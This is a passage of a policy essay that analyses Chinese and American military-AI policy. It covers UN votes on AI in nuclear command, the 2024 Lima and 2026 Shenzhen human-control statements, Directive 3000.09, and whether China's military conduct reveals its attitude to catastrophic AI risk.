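| Early warning and decision support | Covered if critical | Not mentioned | Covered |
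| Asks states to publish a policy | No | No | Yes |
| Outside verification | No | No | No |
| China | Declined the Seoul text | Agreed | Abstained |
| United States | Supported both | Agreed | Opposed |

The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Britain, France and Russia voted against it, according to the United Nations. China abstained, as did India and Pakistan, according to RSIS. China was therefore the only permanent member of the Security Council that did not vote against the resolution.

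China had also abstained in the First Committee on 31 October, according to the UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025). The committee voted separately on two paragraphs, and China abstained on both. One is a warning that malfunctions, intrusions and false outputs in AI systems could lead to the accidental or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The other is a decision to put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026.

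China's abstention on the warning is a little surprising, because Chinese military writers have described many of the same dangers. But Canada, Germany, Japan and Sweden also abstained on that paragraph, so abstaining is weak evidence of indifference to accidental nuclear war. China's abstention on the agenda item, which only provided for another discussion, is slightly more informative, because Canada and Japan voted for that item despite abstaining on the resolution as a whole. The committee did not vote separately on the demand for human control, so China's votes do not show what it thought of that demand.

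The nuclear powers gave different reasons for their votes. According to RSIS, Russia thought it was too early for the Assembly to discuss the subject, because the nuclear-armed states had not yet discussed it among themselves. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text ignored AI's potential benefits for nuclear command. The text does omit these, though it mentions possible benefits for disarmament. Pakistan complained that the resolution overlooked other nuclear risks from AI and the differences in how states manage their command systems.

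RSIS says China's reasoning was similar to that of the other nuclear states, but doesn't specify which of their reasons China shared. If China agreed with Russia, it objected mainly to the forum, but if it agreed with the three Western powers, it probably wants to keep the option of using AI in its own nuclear command.

Bjertén and Varella (2025), in *A New World Order Requires Bold Action*, an editorial for Reaching Critical Will, see "grave danger" in nuclear-armed states opposing the resolution or abstaining. The votes are weaker evidence of danger than this suggests. The Assembly took note of Britain and France's policy of human control in the resolution, and both countries still voted against the resolution. A government can intend to keep people in charge of its nuclear weapons and still not want other countries to set rules for its command system. The same could be true of China.

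### What Chinese strategists fear

Chinese writing on AI and nuclear war describes several dangers that the Lima statement does not cover. Stokes reports one of them, a worry among Chinese experts that American AI could find China's nuclear forces. China needs some of its nuclear weapons to survive an attack in order to deter one, so it moves and hides missile launchers. Software that can search huge numbers of satellite images could make hiding them harder. In a crisis, Chinese leaders who thought the United States had found their launchers might put their nuclear forces on higher alert, or even fire their missiles before they could be destroyed.

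Some of the writers CSET studied fear that cyberattacks on nuclear command systems could create the same pressure. The civilian scholars Ding and Jiang also blame American military AI for the risk of pre-emptive strikes.

These writers worry mainly about what AI would allow the United States to do. Human control over launch decisions would not help much, because an American president could personally order an attack on targets that AI had found. China could therefore be very worried about AI and nuclear war without thinking the Lima statement dealt with the main problem.

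The fear of machines making the decision also appears in Chinese military writing, most clearly in Rong and Hu's *PLA Daily* article on AGI, published two months after Xi and Biden met. Their worry about letting AGI fire weapons is much closer to what the two leaders agreed.

The two fears can lead to opposite policies. A government that fears a faulty machine has reason to slow down its nuclear decisions and keep people involved. If it fears a sudden attack on its leaders and missiles, it may want to automate its response. The Soviet Union feared such an attack in the 1980s and built Perimeter, a system that could pass launch authority to a small crew in a bunker if it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership. A launch still required the crew to act, but the Soviet leaders had delegated part of the decision in advance.

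### The talks of 2026

In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents. Xi and President Donald Trump met in Shenzhen in November. American diplomats told that month's conference in Geneva that the two countries had discussed autonomous weapons, but that discussion does not concern nuclear command.

An incident channel could reduce nuclear danger if it reached the right people. If a Chinese military AI system malfunctioned and sent drones towards an American ship, a Chinese officer who could explain this within minutes might prevent the United States from retaliating. A channel that connected only technology officials, or covered only commercial models, would be much less useful in that situation.

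### A shared fear or a cheap promise

The strongest evidence that the Lima statement required little of either government comes from Sullivan, the American official who announced it. He told journalists that he saw no "imminent risk" of anyone handing control of nuclear weapons to AI, and he presented the statement as a basic principle from which the two countries could build. If neither government intended to delegate launch decisions, both could renounce the idea without changing anything.

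The Party insists on absolute control of the armed forces, so it is especially plausible that Xi would want to keep the decision to launch nuclear weapons for himself, even if he were not worried about AI safety.

But the promise did constrain China somewhat. A nuclear power that fears a surprise attack may want to delegate part of the launch decision, as the Soviet Union did with Perimeter, and China has more reason than the United States to fear losing its arsenal, which is smaller. By agreeing with Biden, Xi made it more embarrassing for China to build a fully automatic version of such a system. China's reported resistance may mean that its officials saw this as a disadvantage, though the quarrel over Taiwan could also explain it.

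The statement is therefore weak evidence that Xi is seriously concerned. If 95% of seriously concerned leaders and 80% of other leaders would have agreed to it, his agreement would raise an analyst's estimate of the probability that he is seriously concerned from 50% to about 54%. These percentages are also invented for illustration.

A published Chinese rule on AI in early warning would be better evidence, especially if it required confirmation from a sensor that does not rely on AI. Such a rule would slow China's response to a real attack, so a government unconcerned about the risk would have less reason to adopt it. Outsiders could not fully verify the rule, but they could compare it with what they observe of China's forces, such as signs that China was keeping its missiles at lower readiness to give its leaders time to check a warning. China might do this for other reasons, such as preventing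 accidents or keeping tighter political control, but the rule would be harder to dismiss as an empty promise if China kept readiness lower while American AI was getting better at finding its missiles.

China would give even stronger evidence of concern by telling the United States about a failure in its own nuclear warning software, because it would be revealing a weakness to its main rival. A launch system that could send orders without a person's approval would be evidence of unconcern, as would a policy of launching on an AI system's warning without an independent check. Such a launch system would break the promise Xi made in Lima, but the policy would not as long as a person approved the launch.

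## Competing Western readings and the American comparison

Western analysts mostly agree about what China has done with military AI but disagree about why. Some think Beijing puts advantage before safety. Others think it is keeping its options open or behaving as any major military power does. Still others think its leaders fear machines they cannot control but fear falling behind the United States more.

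These explanations can overlap. Gregory Allen, who wrote the 2019 CNAS study, heard Chinese officials worry about an AI arms race while Chinese companies were exporting armed drones with autonomous functions.

### Advantage before safety

The case that Beijing puts advantage first rests on its reluctance to restrict itself. Its proposed ban would exempt almost every autonomous weapon the PLA might want, it stopped endorsing the REAIM texts as they became more specific, and it is not known to have cancelled a useful weapon because it was dangerous. Dodge and Hochberg take the hardest line and expect Beijing to cheat on any agreement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, is more measured. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), he says the PLA wants AI so it can decide and act faster than its opponents, and warns that fatal AI mistakes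 will recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider".

Allen's findings on exports are some of the better evidence for this reading. The Chinese company Ziyan had sold the Blowfish A2, a 38-kilogram drone, to the United Arab Emirates and was reportedly discussing sales to Saudi Arabia and Pakistan. Ziyan offered the drone with missiles or machine guns, and its website claimed that it "autonomously performs more complex combat missions". Fear of the United States explains why the PLA would want such drones, but not why China would let a company sell them in the Gulf. A government that worried about autonomous weapons starting wars could have restricted these sales without weakening its own military much.

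But advertising is a poor guide to what a drone can do by itself. Stokes wrote in 2024 that none of the PLA's own lethal weapons appeared to have meaningful AI-enabled autonomy. Selling a drone with a machine gun is also weak evidence of how Beijing would treat something far more dangerous, because such a drone cannot cause a catastrophe unless it sets off a larger war.

Another problem is that the Party, as Stokes observes, values political control above its other aims, including military advantage. Stokes adds that commanders may distrust AI models they cannot explain or predict. The Party already keeps political commissars in its army, and it might also accept a slower army to avoid relying on software it couldn't control. But Stokes, like Nouwens, thinks the same leaders might trust machines more than people, so their wish for control could make them either cautious or reckless.

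### Hedging and ordinary competition

Stokes calls China's policy on autonomous weapons "ambiguous", and that ambiguity leaves Beijing free to build and field them if the technology matures. Kania and the French researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde read the policy much the same way.

Hedging made sense because nobody knew how quickly the technology would develop. The defence executive Zeng Yi predicted in 2018 that lethal autonomous weapons would be commonplace by 2025. In November 2026 experts still saw no evidence that anyone was using fully autonomous ones, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. By renouncing these weapons in 2018, China would have given up a technology that its rivals might later have made work. Openly defending them would have hurt it diplomatically for the sake of weapons that did not yet exist.

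The hedging explanation fits China's record well, partly because it is broad enough to fit almost any record. A vague promise, an abstention and a research programme all keep options open. Hedging is also weak evidence of attitudes, because a government worried about the weapons might hedge if it was unsure of its rivals, and so might one that wanted the weapons but doubted they would work.

Other analysts see little that is unique to China. Kania (2020), in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, noted that militaries worldwide, including those of the United States and Russia, were pursuing the same capabilities. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, wrote in February 2026 of a "growing gap" between diplomacy that stresses the risks of military AI and "the accelerating efforts of militaries worldwide" to adopt it. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*,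 a commentary from the Canadian think tank CIGI, quotes him and notes that Israel, Russia and the United States had also just refused to sign the A Coruña declaration.

This is a good reply to anyone who treats China's conduct as exceptional, but it isn't very reassuring. During the Cold War, American and Soviet leaders behaved as great powers usually do and kept thousands of nuclear weapons ready to launch within minutes. Many of those leaders also feared nuclear war, so ordinary competition doesn't show that the competitors are indifferent to the risk.

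### Fear of losing control and fear of falling behind

China's leaders may be in a similar position with AI, with reason to want limits but not to rely on them. In July 2018 Fu Ying, a senior member of China's legislature, told a conference in Beijing that countries should cooperate to "preemptively prevent the threat of AI". In an interview about the CNAS (2019) study, Allen said that one Chinese official had described how the use of a drone could unintentionally escalate a conflict. A senior scholar at a PLA think tank privately told Allen that he supported "mechanisms that are similar to arms control" but thought they would be uniquely difficult for AI, which is cheap, spreads easily and is hard to monitor.

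Xi's meeting with Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 fits this explanation. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the next day that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA reports that neither government put the agreement in a written statement. In a broader account from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that their countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". This wording covers AI in general, so it is closer to a worry about superintelligence than anything in China's Geneva papers, but Xi gave up nothing by saying it.

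Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, said in 2026 that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" over military AI, according to Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*. Each government would like its rivals to show restraint, but fears that a less scrupulous enemy would exploit any restraint it showed itself. The dilemma makes it hard to tell a fearful government from one that puts advantage first. In this table, 4 is the best outcome for Beijing and 1 the worst.

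| Outcome | If Beijing puts advantage first | If Beijing fears losing control, but fears falling behind more |
|---|---|---|
| China builds, the United States holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| Both build | 2 | 2 |
| The United States builds, China holds back | 1 | 1 |

Suppose Beijing thinks the United States will hold back with probability *p*, and treats the rankings as numerical values. For the fearful government, holding back is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, and building is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is better only if *p* is above one half. For the government that puts advantage first, building is always better by one point.

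If Beijing thinks the United States will probably build, it will build too, whether it is fearful or puts advantage first. PLA contracts, however many there are, therefore cannot show which column describes it. Only the advantage-first column is strictly a prisoner's dilemma. The other is an assurance game, because a fearful government will hold back if it is sure enough that its rival will too.

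A credible offer of mutual restraint would be more revealing, but still limited evidence. Even a government that puts advantage first would rather both sides hold back than both build, so it might sign a treaty and keep to it if inspectors would catch any cheating. The two kinds of government should differ more over inspection. A fearful government wants strict inspection of both sides because it has no plan to cheat, while a government that hopes to cheat wants weak inspection. However, a fearful government might still resist inspectors who could expose its military weaknesses.

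### Directive 3000.09 and American policy in 2026

The Pentagon issued its public policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012 and last revised it in January 2023, according to a Congressional Research Service primer (2026). The 2012 text defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator", as FAS, an American science policy group, reported at the time. This definition covers far more weapons than China's five characteristics do.

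But the directive does not ban these weapons. The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them. Some supervised defences against sudden attacks are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the review if the military urgently needs a weapon.

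A commander could satisfy the requirement for "appropriate" judgement by deciding where and when to launch a weapon that then chooses its own targets. Mako criticizes the same vagueness in China's promise of "appropriate" human involvement.

The American directive is still better evidence of caution than anything the PLA has published, because it covers development as well as use and can delay a weapon that the military wants. It is designed to reduce failures that could lead to unintended attacks. The 2012 version listed malfunctions, software errors, lost communications and enemy cyberattacks as possible causes, much the same dangers that PLA writers describe. Garamone (2023) reports in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that the 2023 revision kept the requirement for commanders and operators to use these weapons with care and obey the law of war.

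American policy shifted towards speed in 2026. On 5 June a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, told the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. Senator Ruben Gallego's office quotes the memorandum as aiming to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The Pentagon does not seem to have published a new text since the 3 September deadline. A new version could be stricter in some respects. CSIS wants the definition to include the software that chooses targets as well as the drone that hits them, which could bring more systems under review.

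The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine in April. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report on NDTV, says the doctrine foresees AI that "initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine adds that the speed of war and the progress of America's adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This may well be true today, but the doctrine passage is about the future.

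Other decisions have also been about speed. On 28 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to finish legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information, and told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* notes that the order did not change the rules on using the weapons. Two days later Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon wants it to begin operating by 1 October 2027.

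### Washington's case against binding rules

The American government argues that states do not need a new treaty on autonomous weapons because the laws of war already apply to them. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, it also argued that autonomy could protect civilians by making attacks more accurate. For example, a missile that recognized a school bus in its path could turn away faster than a human operator could react. If states banned autonomy before they understood it, they might also ban such missiles.

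This argument is serious, but it is stronger against a broad ban than a narrow one, because a treaty could prohibit weapons whose effects nobody can predict and still allow the missile. Existing law is also harder to enforce if each country reviews its own weapons by its own methods, as China pointed out in 2016.

Some of the opposition is plainly about freedom of action. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, an agency report on a Singaporean news site, describes the United States and Russia as wanting "a freer hand" to develop autonomous weapons. At the APEC summit in Shenzhen, Trump went further and opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He called AI "almost completely good" but said people had to watch it carefully. Xi and other Asian leaders called for regulation at the same summit, according to WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics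 eclipse talk* (2026).

The American record would also show indifference to catastrophe if judged by the standard critics apply to China. The United States buys military AI on a large scale, keeps the option of complete autonomy, opposes a binding treaty and voted against UN resolutions on which China only abstained. It also put heavy pressure on Anthropic to drop its limits on fully autonomous weapons.

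Both governments could be indifferent to the risk, but we would expect the same conduct if they were worried about AI and didn't trust each other. Singling out China requires evidence that rivalry with the United States cannot explain. If Chinese leaders had ignored a specific warning that a system might escape control, even though waiting would not have put them behind, that would be strong evidence. Refusing a mutual limit that both sides could verify would be weaker evidence, because inspection might reveal military secrets. Rivalry explains Ziyan's exports poorly, but they concern a much smaller danger.

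### Is American policy more open to scrutiny?

Defenders of the United States reply, with good reason, that the two cases differ because outsiders can examine American policy and American legislators can challenge it. The Pentagon published Directive 3000.09 in full. One week after Trump signed his memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth asking how the Pentagon would limit the dangers if it sped up fielding, shortened tests or reduced human judgement. No member of China's legislature could publicly question the PLA in this way.

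But the United States is less open than this suggests. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it, and journalists reported the changes about two months later. Only the 2018 edition is publicly available. The Pentagon had also not published the memo on the new command's deadlines when Vincent obtained it.

Congress also has limited power over the new command. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the president can create it under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days. The Senate would have to confirm the commander, and some of the command's special budget powers may need legislation. But the memo that Vincent obtained tells officials that Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not legislate.

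Scrutiny also does not always produce restraint. The Senate Armed Services Committee is pushing in the same direction as the Pentagon on this question, and its own defence bill proposes a very similar command that would have its own budget and the power to run operational tests.

Openness is a good reason to think the United States is more likely than China to discover and correct a dangerous mistake, but a much weaker reason to think American leaders worry more about catastrophe. Senators would ask a president awkward questions about losing control of AI even if the president had never thought about it, whereas Xi could be very worried about it without facing such questions.

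### From military conduct to frontier AI

The full argument from China's military record to its attitude to catastrophic risk has four steps:

1. China builds military AI quickly and resists limits on it.
2. It does so because its leaders put advantage before safety.
3. They would treat the most capable general AI in the same way.
4. Outsiders should therefore discount their warnings about losing control of AI.

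The comparison with the United States weakens the second step, since rivalry could explain the same conduct. The third step has further problems, because different institutions handle military AI and general AI. Civilian ministries and the internet regulator write most of the rules for commercial models, not the PLA or the foreign ministry. The best reply to this objection is that Xi has authority over all of them and has personally promoted military AI. That is a strong reply about who would decide in a crisis, but one leader can want a military that adopts AI quickly and a cautious civilian regulator, just as an American president can be responsible for both the Pentagon and aviation safety.

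The risks differ too. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter for the Swedish peace institute SIPRI, calls AI's effects on security "a multifaceted issue that requires a multifaceted response". A defender of the argument could reply that leaders who accept unreliable weapons are careless by habit and will probably accept unreliable general AI. The PLA's interest in commercial language models makes this more plausible, since the same model could have both military and general uses.

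History gives some support to both sides. In 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons while the United States was improving its nuclear missiles, which shows that a government can be restrained about one catastrophic weapon while competing hard over another. A few years later the Soviet Union joined the treaty banning biological weapons but secretly expanded its own programme, so anyone who expected it to be as ruthless about biological weapons as about missiles would have been right.

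Competitive pressure may lead a government to build dangerous AI systems even if it fears them. If China's leaders always give in to that pressure, their private fears won't protect anyone while the competition continues. But those fears matter to anyone trying to negotiate an end to it, because a fearful government would have more reason to keep an agreement it could verify. According to the South China Morning Post, the UN's top disarmament researcher said in Beijing in July 2026 that a global convention on military AI was unrealistic for now, but saw broad agreement on human control over the use of force.

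Selective translation can distort the evidence. If a Chinese analyst translated the American doctrine's sentence about "completely autonomous systems" but left out its warning that relying on AI alone "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas", her readers would think the Pentagon had no doubts. Western readers of *PLA Daily* can make the same mistake, or the opposite one if they read only its warnings. The large surveys by CSET, CNA and Takagi greatly reduce this risk because they did not rely on a few striking quotations. But they sampled people whose job is to think about war, so they may be a poor guide to what China's leaders think about superintelligence, just as a survey of American officers would be a poor guide to what the White House thinks about it.

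China's secrecy makes any restraint hard to notice. Suppose, using invented figures, that if each government had an internal rule strict enough to keep dangerous AI out of service, outsiders would have a 70% chance of learning about the American rule and a 10% chance of learning about the Chinese one. An analyst who initially thinks each government is 50% likely to have such a rule, and then finds no sign of either, should lower her estimate to about 23% for the United States but only to about 47% for China.

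Critics can answer that Beijing chose this secrecy, and that a government that wanted to reassure others would publish more. This complaint is fair and justifies preparing for the possibility that China has no rule. But the weaker side in a military competition has more to hide, whether or not it is careful.
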